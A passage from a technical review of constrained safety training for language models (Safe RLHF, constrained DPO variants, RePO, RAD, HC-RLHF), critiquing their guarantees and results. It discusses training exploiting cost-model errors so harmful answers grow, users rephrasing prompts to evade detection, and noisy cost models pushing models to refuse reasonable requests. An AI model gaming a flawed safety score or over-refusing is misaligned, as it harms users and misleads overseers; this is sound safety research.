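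In the fast/slow problem, suppose that the reference policy picks each action half the time and that β = 0.1. The KL penalty is then equivalent, up to a constant, to the entropy bonus from the theory of last iterates. The earlier result therefore still holds, and the best policy acts fast exactly a quarter of the time at a λ of about 0.91.

The right λ depends on the reference policy. If that policy acted fast 90% of the time, λ would have to be 1.13, and if it acted fast 10% of the time, 0.69. Developers therefore can't reuse one base model's λ for another.

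### Comparisons instead of reinforcement learning

The formula doesn't yield a usable language model by itself, because $Z_\lambda(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids computing the sum. For λ = 0, the formula rearranges to

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\ln Z(x).$$

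When annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, only the difference in reward matters, so the $Z$ terms cancel. The language model itself can therefore learn to predict the annotators' choices through ordinary supervised learning, without a separate reward model or PPO.

With a constraint, DPO would need comparisons that follow $r-\lambda c$, but annotators rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this by relabelling the data with a trained reward model and a trained cost model. For the current $\lambda$, their method, Constrained DPO, scores both answers in each pair and draws a winner at random, with a probability that depends on the difference in $r-\lambda c$. It then runs DPO on the new labels, measures the resulting model's average cost, adjusts $\lambda$ and repeats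 the process.

The researchers proved that the duality gap is zero and that DPO on the relabelled data has the same optimum as the Lagrangian. The second result requires a sufficiently large dataset that fits the preference model perfectly.

They trained Llama-2-7B with a cost limit of 0 and tested it on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, with five answers to each:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
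|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

With λ = 0.4, the model uses almost all of the permitted cost. Its higher reward does not show that Constrained DPO is a better optimiser than Safe RLHF, because Beaver-v1 had a much lower cost and came from a different base model. The costs of individual answers had a standard deviation of 16.7, so a single answer could be far over the limit.

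### Finding λ before training

Constrained DPO needs a new training run for each λ. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds λ first, so it needs only one run. The paper also points out that the λ update in Constrained DPO doesn't prevent λ from falling below zero. If a model were well within its limit, λ could become negative, and training would then reward harm.

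Their main method, MoCAN, works as follows:

1. The reference model writes many answers to each prompt, in their experiment 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A reward model and a cost model score the answers.
3. The program finds the λ that minimises $D$ on the stored scores.
4. A single DPO run trains the language model on pairs relabelled with $r-\lambda c$.

The stored scores can be reused for any limit, so testing a new limit takes a quick calculation and one more training run. Huang and colleagues state the limit as a margin by which the trained model must be safer, on average, than the reference model. Scores learned only from comparisons have no fixed zero, but they can still be used to measure this margin because the zero point cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

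A second method, PeCAN, is for developers who have comparisons but no scoring models. It uses DPO to train one language model for helpfulness and another for safety. The rearranged formula turns their probabilities into scores, which the program uses to find λ and train a third model.

Huang and colleagues proved that the solution is unique if a strictly feasible policy exists and the cost varies among answers to the same prompt. Gradient descent then finds λ quickly. They also proved a theorem about the true cost, which most work in this area does not address. If the scoring models have a typical error of ε on the reference model's answers, the trained policy misses the true margin by at most a constant times ε. The theorem assumes that the best policy also meets the limit according to the learned cost model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* argues that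 this assumption is hard to verify.

Measuring the error on the reference model's answers can also hide serious mistakes. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and its combined score is 1.4 higher than every other answer's. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies its relative weight by about 1.2 million, so it makes up more than half of the new policy's answers. If the cost model has wrongly scored this answer as safe, the average error on the reference model's answers barely changes, and a sample of 128 of those answers would almost certainly miss it.

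The experiments used Alpaca-7B and eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4. The safety improvement the program predicted from the stored scores closely matched the improvement after training, and the models nearly met their margins. The Peking team's cost model supplied the scores for both training and this test. The result therefore supports the method for finding λ but does not show whether the cost model measured harm accurately.

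### Removing the reward and cost models

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* keeps λ adaptive but drops both scoring models. Its method, PD-DPO, first trains a helpful model $\pi_r$ by DPO. It then trains the final model on harmlessness comparisons. With $y_-$ as the less harmful answer and $y_+$ as the more harmful one, its loss simplifies to

$$-\mathbb{E}\,\ln\sigma\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_r(y_-|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_r(y_+|x)}\Big]\Big).$$

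The original reference model cancels out, leaving ordinary DPO for harmlessness with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ in place of β. A larger λ lets the final model move further from the helpful one. After each round, people judge whether a sample of the model's answers is safe, and the program uses their judgements to estimate the cost and update λ.

The theorem bounds both the loss of reward and the excess cost after $K$ rounds by a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, plus errors from estimating the cost and from gaps in the data. This is the familiar guarantee for a mixture policy, which is drawn at random from all $K$ rounds. The error from gaps in the data grows with the number of possible pairs of prompts and answers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{2300}$ answers of 512 tokens to a single prompt, so no dataset could cover them well enough for the bound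 to be useful. An extended version collects new comparisons where the data are sparse, but its bound still requires more rounds than there are possible pairs.

The researchers tested two simplified versions on Alpaca-7B. One keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and updates λ using the Peking team's cost model, so it loses part of the saving. These updates took less than an hour on four GPUs and clearly improved the scores. Both versions outscored every other method tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to give false answers.

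One of those methods was SafeDPO (2025), which needs only one trained model. It swaps the labels in a pair if annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, then runs DPO. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* attributes SafeDPO's weaker results to inefficient learning about cost.

### A guarantee for the final policy

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* adapts to RLHF the optimistic method that Ding and colleagues had analysed for general CMDPs, so that the convergence guarantee covers the last model from a run instead of one drawn at random. Each trial step predicts the policy and λ. The method then uses the predicted λ to update the policy and the predicted policy to update λ.

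The researchers proved that the distance from the final policy and λ to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor ρ per round. The theorem assumes that scores are bounded, that a strictly feasible policy exists and that the reference model gives every possible answer at least a minimum probability. It also assumes that the program can adjust each answer's probability separately and calculate averages exactly.

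For a neural network, the corresponding result guarantees only that the final policy is near the best policy the network can represent. The remaining error can be as large as $2/(1-\rho)$ times a term that measures the inaccuracy of each update. If ρ were 0.999, that factor would be 2,000.

In a test with two actions, a 30% limit on the rewarding action and β = 0.05, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the optimistic method converged. The KL penalty therefore doesn't prevent oscillation if the steps are too large.

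The language-model experiment used a simpler algorithm than the one in the proof. It trained Alpaca-7B with ordinary PPO and changed only the update of λ. Each update changes ln λ in proportion to $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the amount by which the cost currently exceeds the limit. For example, if the excess has fallen from 2 to 1, ln λ stays the same because the cost is already falling. Over the whole run, the total change in ln λ is proportional to the sum of all the excesses plus the latest one, apart from a constant. This is the integral and proportional control that Stooke and colleagues had used on robots, applied to ln λ.

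The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the standard version ended up less safe. The researchers had deliberately made the standard method unstable by choosing large steps, with a step size for λ of 0.5, compared with at most 0.04 in Safe RLHF. The experiment shows that the correction tolerates badly chosen step sizes, but not that it improves on a well-tuned standard method.

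### Setting λ while the model is in use

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged. Its method, LARA, finds λ from a small set of prompts and scored answers, much as MoCAN does. For each user's prompt, the model generates $N$ answers and LARA returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$, a procedure called Best-of-N.

The theorem bounds the error in λ in terms of the numbers of prompts and answers per prompt, but the bound is extremely loose when β is small. If rewards, costs and λ are all at most 1 in size and β = 0.1, bringing the error term for sampled answers below 0.1 requires more than $10^{70}$ answers per prompt. With β = 1, a few hundred million would be enough.

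The researchers also say that the calibrated λ corresponds exactly to the constrained optimum when the system uses Best-of-N. The fast/slow problem is a counterexample. At λ = 0.91, the slow action scores 0.20 and the fast one 0.09, so Best-of-N acts fast only if all $N$ candidates are fast. With the even reference, this happens 25% of the time for $N = 2$, 6% for $N = 4$ and 0.1% for $N = 10$. Just below λ = 0.8, it acts fast nearly all the time. Sampling the candidates with probabilities proportional to $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$ would approach the correct mix as $N$ grows.

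In practice the calibration worked better than this example suggests, probably because real answers have many different scores. With 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, values of λ below the calibrated one broke the cost limit, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Best-of-N came close to SafeDPO without retraining, but Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and safety.

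When GPT-4o-mini judged the Llama model's answers, however, changing λ from 0 to the calibrated 0.6 or to 2.0 made little difference. The researchers think this is because GPT-4o-mini tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Another possible explanation is that λ mostly changed features that affect the cost model's scores but not other judges' ratings.

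### Whether λ should adapt at all

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* rejects the search for the right λ. Its researchers argue that adaptive methods guarantee the limit only on average over the training run, and that nobody can average the weights of large models. They fix a large λ by hand and penalise only the excess over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

This solves the fast/slow problem for any λ above 0.8. Up to $p = 0.25$, acting fast more often raises the reward without incurring a penalty, and beyond that the penalty outweighs the gain. With the KL penalty from the earlier example, the threshold is 0.91, the same as the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The designer therefore only has to set λ high enough, whereas an ordinary fixed penalty has to be exactly right.

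The criticism of Lagrangian methods is overstated. With a KL penalty, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* itself uses, an ordinary Lagrangian also has a single best policy at the right λ, and optimistic methods have guarantees for the final policy.

The certificate in the paper's title is a theorem. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and λ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy for the new objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the constrained optimum has a non-negative average reward. Doubling the required λ removes the need for this assumption.

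The certificate guarantees nothing at the settings the researchers used. With λ = 20 and scores clipped at 50, ε is 2.5 even without the repair. The cost is a probability between 0 and 1, so every policy satisfies the certified bound. Reducing ε to 0.05 would require a λ of 1,000, or 2,000 with the repair. The theorem also covers only the average learned cost, as the researchers acknowledge, although they criticise Safe RLHF for not protecting individual answers. The listed limits, −0.4 and −0.5, are negative, so no policy could meet them. If the researchers used the opposite sign, as Safe RLHF does, a limit of 0.5 would still allow half of all answers to have the maximum cost.

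During training, the program applies the penalty whenever the average cost of a batch is over the limit, so the weight on cost switches between 0 and 20 instead of changing gradually. Small batches trigger the penalty too often. In the fast/slow problem, a policy exactly at the limit would trigger it in 26% of batches of four, which pushes the policy to be more cautious than necessary.

A similar effect may explain the results at λ = 30, where every answer scored as safe but many became much less helpful. In the theory, raising λ further above the threshold does not change the best policy, but the trained models evidently did not behave like that policy.

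The best evidence for the method is an experiment that varied the cost model and the training objective separately. People judged the answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of attempts to get past a model's safeguards:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adaptive λ | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | penalty on the excess | 67.5% | 62.5% |
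| New classifier | adaptive λ | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | penalty on the excess | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The new objective helped with both cost models. But without the average cost of each trained model, these results do not show whether adaptive λ failed to enforce the cost limit or the limit was too loose.

The researchers' criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model is less convincing. They argue that ranking safe answers against each other can push the cost of one above zero, into the unsafe range. In their example with five answers, a safe answer gets a cost of 0.1 because they count twice as many comparisons as safety labels. The published Safe RLHF loss includes a safety label for each answer in every comparison, which would give the same answer a cost of −0.45.

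They also report that the Safe RLHF cost model flagged 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe and had an overall accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported 95.6% for their cost model. A gap this large suggests that the two teams applied the model or its threshold differently, which could also have affected the first two rows of the table.

The paper gives a stronger guarantee for Best-of-N, which applies to each answer but still only to its learned cost. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. Discarding every candidate over the limit would reduce ε to zero and make λ unnecessary.

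### From exact policies to trained networks

The closed form describes a policy that can give any answer any probability. DPO trains a network on a limited set of answers, and its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers in each pair. Suppose the fast/slow agent has a third action, with a cost of 10, that never appears in the training data. A policy that acts fast 20% of the time, acts slowly 60% of the time and takes the third action 20% of the time fits the comparisons perfectly, because the ratio of fast to slow is still one to three. Its average cost is 2.2, almost nine times the limit. The loss doesn't penalize the third action, although the way the network generalizes may still keep it rare.

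Random errors also matter, even for answers that appear in the data. At λ = 0.91, the relabelling in Constrained DPO and MoCAN would make the fast action the winner in about 47% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, this slight disadvantage produces the mix of one to three. After 1,000 comparisons, a sampling error of one standard deviation would move the probability of acting fast from 25% to either 15% or 39%. Training on the exact probabilities instead of randomly drawn winners would avoid this error.

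*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* leaves policies with a limited number of weights to future work, because the problem may no longer be convex in those weights. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* covers such policies in a general framework that includes constrained reinforcement learning. It proves that its method approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the weights bring no further improvement. But the theorem requires the objective to be strongly curved in the multiplier λ, and an ordinary Lagrangian is linear in λ. Regularizing λ would supply the curvature but slightly change the solution. Even then, a stationary point could be far from the best policy, or could exceed the constraint limit with λ at its maximum.

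## What a satisfied constraint says about harmful answers

Even when constrained training keeps the average learned cost of a language model's answers below the limit, users can still receive harmful answers for three reasons. A low average can include a minority of bad answers, developers estimate the average from a limited sample, and the cost model that scores the answers makes mistakes. Researchers have proposed remedies for all three problems, but those for the cost model's mistakes are the weakest.

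### Averages that hide harmful answers

Suppose 95% of a model's answers have a cost of −4 and the other 5%, which are clearly harmful, have a cost of 10. The average is −3.3, so the model meets the limit of −3 that Safe RLHF used in its later rounds. With these two costs, the limit allows up to 7% of answers to be harmful. Making the harmless answers even more cautious raises that share. If their cost fell to −15, for example, up to 48% of answers could be harmful.

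This can happen because the costs can be negative. If every harmful answer had a cost of 1 and every other answer a cost of 0, the average cost would be the share of harmful answers, and a limit of 0.05 on it would be a chance constraint.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation". To demonstrate it, they chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met a limit of 0 on average, although nearly half of its answers were over 0. Safe RLHF therefore put little pressure on the model to change, and at the end of training about a third of the answers in each batch were still over 0.

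Their method, RePO, replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(0, C)$, so that an answer below the limit cannot offset one above it. It separates each batch by cost, then trains on the harmless answers for helpfulness alone and on the harmful ones for a combination of helpfulness and lower cost, weighted by λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also penalises only the cost above the limit, but it applies the penalty to the batch average, so harmless answers can still offset harmful ones in the same batch.

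RePO aims for an average excess of exactly zero. The excess is never negative, so no policy is strictly feasible, and the usual proof of a zero duality gap does not apply. For the same reason, λ can never fall. Peng and colleagues capped λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for a smaller Llama model. Once λ reaches the cap, the method penalizes each answer's excess with a fixed weight.

They scored the trained models on test prompts with the cost model that had guided the training:

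| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Answers over 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 56.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | supervised only | 7.51 | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% |

The Peking team trained Beaver-v1, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B, with a cost limit of 0. The average cost of its answers is 12.5 below that limit, but almost a tenth of them exceed it. RePO more than halved that share while lowering the average only slightly, as expected of a method that targets the worst answers.

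The Llama results are harder to interpret because the average also fell a lot. Peng and colleagues argue that comparing the two methods isolates the effect of ignoring negative costs. But their RePO run on Llama also used 2.5 times the learning rate of the Safe RLHF run and scaled the reward down. Safe RLHF with a stricter limit might also have reduced the share of harmful answers, but they did not test that.

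### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's costs with the reference model's at every quantile. The 90% quantile is the cost that 90% of answers do not exceed. If the trained model's cost is no higher at any quantile, its cost distribution is at least as safe as the reference model's in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Its worst 1% of answers are then no worse than the reference model's worst 1%.

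Dominance either holds or does not, which makes it awkward to train for. Their method, RAD, replaces it with a measure of improvement. If $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ are the two models' costs at quantile $q$, the constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa.$$

The weights $w(q)$ set how much each quantile counts. With equal weights, all answers count equally. Putting all the weight on the highest quantiles gives a measure related to CVaR, the average cost of the worst cases.

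RAD's constraint counts the quantiles that improve and ignores those that get worse. Suppose the reference model's answers all cost 0, and the trained model's cost −11 in 95% of cases and 100 in the rest. With equal weights, the left-hand side is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which satisfies κ = 10. But the average cost is only −5.45, so an ordinary limit of −10 on the average would reject this model. With equal weights, RAD's constraint is looser than a limit on the average, although it was meant to be stricter, because every policy that lowers the average cost by κ also satisfies RAD's constraint, but some policies that satisfy it don't lower the average by that much.

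Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not certify dominance. Their guarantee subtracts a term for the quantiles that get worse, and they report that this term typically approaches zero as training converges. Protection against rare harm therefore depends on how training turns out and on the choice of weights.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10 and compared it with Safe RLHF at a limit of −10. The two settings are comparable because the reference model's average cost was about 0. They used the cost model from training to classify answers as safe or unsafe. In a separate test on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two answers or declared a tie.

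| Weights in RAD | Safe answers, by the training cost model | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 92% | 38.0% and 39.8% |
| one quantile only | 88% | 39.6% and 31.8% |
| highest quantiles only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% and 24.9% |
| rising as a power of $q$ | 96% | 30.4% and 20.7% |
| rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% and 19.9% |

The same cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, so equal weights brought no improvement. The versions that stress high costs did better on both tests. With CVaR weights, the average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's but the costs of the worst answers were lower, which is the trade-off these weights are meant to produce. The HarmBench differences are modest, and for some versions they are no larger than the variation among the three training runs. Pairwise comparisons also do not show how often either model did serious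 harm.

### Limiting how many examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a chance constraint to supervised fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model on new examples and may damage its safety by accident. They take 5,000 prompts with stored safe answers and measure how much less likely each answer becomes. If $\Delta_i$ is the fall in the logarithm of answer $i$'s probability, the constraint is

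$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \ \le\ \alpha.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, at most 5% of the stored answers may lose more than about a tenth of their probability.

Gradient-based training cannot use an indicator because it jumps from 0 to 1. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with the ramp $\max(0,\ 1+10(\Delta_i-\tau))$, which is never smaller than the indicator. At τ = 0.1, the ramp is ten times the positive part of $\Delta_i$, so the program requires the average of $\max(0,\Delta_i)$ to be at most 0.005. This enforces the original constraint, because if more than 5% of the answers had falls above 0.1, those answers alone would push the average over 0.005. The chance constraint has again become a limit on an average, but, as in RePO, improvements on some answers cannot offset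 losses on others.

Each training step follows the ordinary gradient unless that would break the constraint. In that case, the program makes the smallest correction that brings the predicted value back within the limit, much as a robot's safety layer makes the smallest change to a command. The guarantee that the model never leaves the safe set assumes exact values of the constraint and its gradient, but the program estimates both from ten examples at a time.

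To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned three models on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive, with harmful answers making up half of the training data. A classifier then checked the models' answers to 700 harmful prompts. For the film-review task, it flagged 35.0% of the smaller Qwen model's answers before fine-tuning, 54.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34.0% after fine-tuning with the constraint. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 78.6%, 91.0% and 77.6%. The method thus prevented almost all the damage from fine-tuning, but the constraint is relative to a starting model that often gave harmful answers already. Across all the models and tasks, the classifier still flagged between 34% and 79% of the constrained models' answers.

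α also doesn't control the rate of harmful answers. In one set of tests, changing it from 1% to 20% left the flagged share between 30% and 32%. The likelihood of a stored safe answer is a poor measure of harmlessness, as earlier results had already shown. After the researchers first trained each model on the 5,000 safe answers, the flagged share fell for the smaller Qwen model but rose from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest using a learned model to score the model's own answers instead, which would remove this problem but introduce the scorer's errors.

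The protection can also reduce accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the constrained version of the smaller Qwen model got 26.7% right, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Two other defences with similar flagged rates scored about 14%, so the constraint balanced safety and accuracy better than they did on this task.

### What a safety test can certify

All these methods measure costs on a sample of answers, and a sample can make a model look safer than it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the Seldonian framework. An algorithm in this framework must keep the probability of returning an unsafe result below a level δ that the user chooses, and it is allowed to return no result.

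Their procedure, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. The program divides the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains a language model on the first set, with a stricter constraint than the real one. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must be within the limit $d$, which makes the model more likely to pass the test.
3. The trained model answers the $m$ test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
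4. The program returns the model only if
$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\ \le\ d,$$
where $\bar C$ is the average cost in the test, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. For δ = 0.1 and a large test set, $t$ is about 1.28. Otherwise the program reports "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

The left-hand side is an upper confidence bound. Constrained DPO's answers had a standard deviation of 16.7, so the margin $t s/\sqrt m$ is 0.34 with 4,000 test answers and would be 2.2 with 100. The algorithm as printed compares the bound with 0 instead of $d$, which is correct only when $d = 0$.

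The theorem guarantees that the whole procedure has a probability of at most δ of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds $d$. This probability applies before anyone runs the procedure. With δ = 0.1, a model that has passed does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being within the limit. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, about one in ten would pass, and every model the procedure returned would violate the constraint, even though the theorem held.

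It also applies to only one attempt. If a developer trained ten such models and tested each on a fresh test set, the chance of at least one pass would be about 65%. Reusing the same test set while adjusting the training would violate the assumption that the test answers are independent of the model.

The HC-RLHF test gives high confidence only about the average cost, so a model can pass even if one answer in 20 is harmful. The model in the first example, with 5% of its answers at a cost of 10, has an average cost of −3.3 and a standard deviation of 3.05. With 1,000 test answers, the margin is 0.12, so the upper bound on the average would typically be about −3.18 and the model would pass at a limit of −3.

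Another assumption is that the sample average follows a normal distribution. That is usually a good approximation for thousands of answers, but not if very rare answers have enormous costs, because a sample may contain none of them. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only known bounds on the cost. If costs lie between −20 and 20, its margin for 4,000 answers is 0.68.

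In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and δ = 0.1, every model passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only 4% of the time, so the result supports the claim. But the experiments are stronger evidence about the training than about the test, because the test never had to reject a model. The researchers trained with a stricter constraint, whose multiples they chose by trial, and this had already made every model safe enough.

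In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, once at each of five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed those at −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful for 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's for 29, with 25 ties.

A more basic problem is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that give Safe RLHF's costs a fixed zero. Adding an arbitrary constant to every score could therefore turn a pass at $d = 0$ into a failure. The statistics are sound, but the certified number isn't tied to what people would call safe. RAD's cost model also lacks a fixed zero. This doesn't affect its constraint, which uses differences from the reference model, but the percentages of safe answers in the table above depend on where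 zero falls.

### What the cost model's errors do

Even when trained on safety labels, a cost model only estimates human judgement. Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" cost model on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF and used it to evaluate their models. It ranked pairs of answers correctly 70.44% of the time and predicted safety labels correctly 85.83% of the time.

Suppose a language model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful, and the cost model misclassifies 14.17% of each kind. The equal error rates are an assumption, because the published figure is a single overall accuracy.

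| | Cost above 0 | Cost of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful answers | 43 | 7 |
| 950 harmless answers | 135 | 815 |

The cost model would flag 178 of 1,000 answers as harmful when only 50 are, and three quarters of those flags would be false alarms. It would also miss 7 of the 50 harmful answers. If the language model stopped giving harmful answers, the cost model would still flag 142 of 1,000. A 5% limit on flagged answers would then force the language model to avoid some harmless answers, which is one way safety training can make a model refuse reasonable requests.

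If both error rates were known and constant, a developer could correct for them. With these numbers, the true harmful share would be the flagged share minus 14.17 percentage points, divided by 0.7166. But the error rates depend on which answers are being classified. Safe RLHF's cost models had an accuracy on safety labels of 95.62% in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. By the second round, the team had begun adding red-team prompts and the language models had become safer.

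Some of the error also comes from disagreement among annotators, who agreed with each other on only 66.53% of safety comparisons. A cost model with 70.44% accuracy is therefore not obviously worse than another annotator. A better network cannot fully solve this problem, because many pairs have no settled answer for it to learn.

### Training against a flawed score

The table of errors describes answers the language model gave before it was trained with the cost model. Training changes its answers and tends to favour those with wrong scores. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes this to uncertainty in a reward model trained on limited data, combined with a shift towards answers unlike those in the data.

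The effect can be large even when the constraint holds. Suppose training eliminates every flagged answer in the table. Of the 822 that remain, 7 are harmful, or 0.9%. Suppose also that these 7 earn 0.3 more reward than the others, perhaps because they give full instructions where a safe answer would not. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies their probability relative to the others by $e^3$, or about 20. Harmful answers would then make up about 15% of the total, three times their share at the start. A limit on the learned cost would not prevent this, because the cost model scores all the remaining harmful answers as safe.

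Researchers have studied the general pattern mostly for rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised against those. This let them compare the score being optimised with the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true score improves for a while and then often falls. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem. In a post about the work, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao reports that simple formulas fit the curves surprisingly well.

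Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to this problem in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They studied rewards that combine several simpler scores, each for a different quality of the text. Beyond some point, raising a score no longer improves the text, and they found that the location of these points depends strongly on how the scores are correlated. They then set a limit on each score at its point and used Lagrange multipliers to adjust the scores' weights. This kept every score in the range where it was a useful guide and improved the evaluation results.

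Here the limit prevents the agent from pushing a score too far, whereas in Safe RLHF it requires the agent to lower the cost far enough. Safe RLHF still has some of the same protection, because λ falls once the average cost is under the limit, and training then puts less weight on lowering the cost further. Training that simply minimised the cost would keep lowering it. But the protection works only if the limit is in the range where the cost model is reliable, which somebody has to find.

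Choosing the target score requires a better judge than the score itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a learned reward model instead of the original's rule-based rewards. To choose the target, the researchers trained a model to maximise the reward without a KL penalty and compared its scores with those of a gold model. In the constrained run, the language model reached that target while staying as close as possible to its starting point. A developer of a real chatbot has no gold model and would need people to judge the answers at many stages of training.

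There is less direct evidence about over-optimised costs. Peng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge safety, mostly on prompts from other datasets. For Alpaca-7B, the cost model had rated 90.6% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 80.7% for SACPO, a method based on direct preference optimisation. GPT-4 reversed the order, with 51.2% for Safe RLHF and 59.5% for SACPO. Over-optimisation is one plausible explanation, since Safe RLHF had trained against that cost model. But the prompts were also different, and for Llama the cost model and GPT-4 ranked the two methods in the same order. RePO was rated safest in every case, so its advantage does not come only from exploiting the cost model.

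The strongest evidence that a satisfied constraint can mean fewer harmful answers comes from Safe RLHF, where human annotators, rather than the cost model, measured a steep fall in harmful answers. The learned cost must therefore have followed human judgement fairly well during those runs. In each round, the Peking University team collected fresh labels and trained a new cost model, which gave them the chance to correct mistakes that the previous language model had learned to exploit.

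### Prompts unlike those in training

Whether a model meets a limit on average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the model with costs of −4 and 10 gives harmful answers to all attacks and to no other prompts. When 5% of prompts are attacks, the average is −3.3. If the share rises to 10%, the average becomes −2.6 and the model breaks the limit of −3, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The mix is unlikely to stay the same, because people who want harmful answers will keep trying new prompts until something works.

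The theorem behind HC-RLHF assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, and that harmful requests that were rare in training may become common. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives a similar warning about its choice of λ. It describes its constraint as soft, meaning that it penalizes expected harm.

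New prompts can also make the cost model less accurate. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 for the other datasets because they doubted that the cost model could judge those prompts accurately. A developer who monitored a chatbot with the same cost model could miss a rise in harm, because the scores would be least reliable on the new prompts. The convergence proofs for constrained training don't rule out this error, because *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* and similar papers define the goal in terms of the learned scores.

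### The case for a limit that people can check

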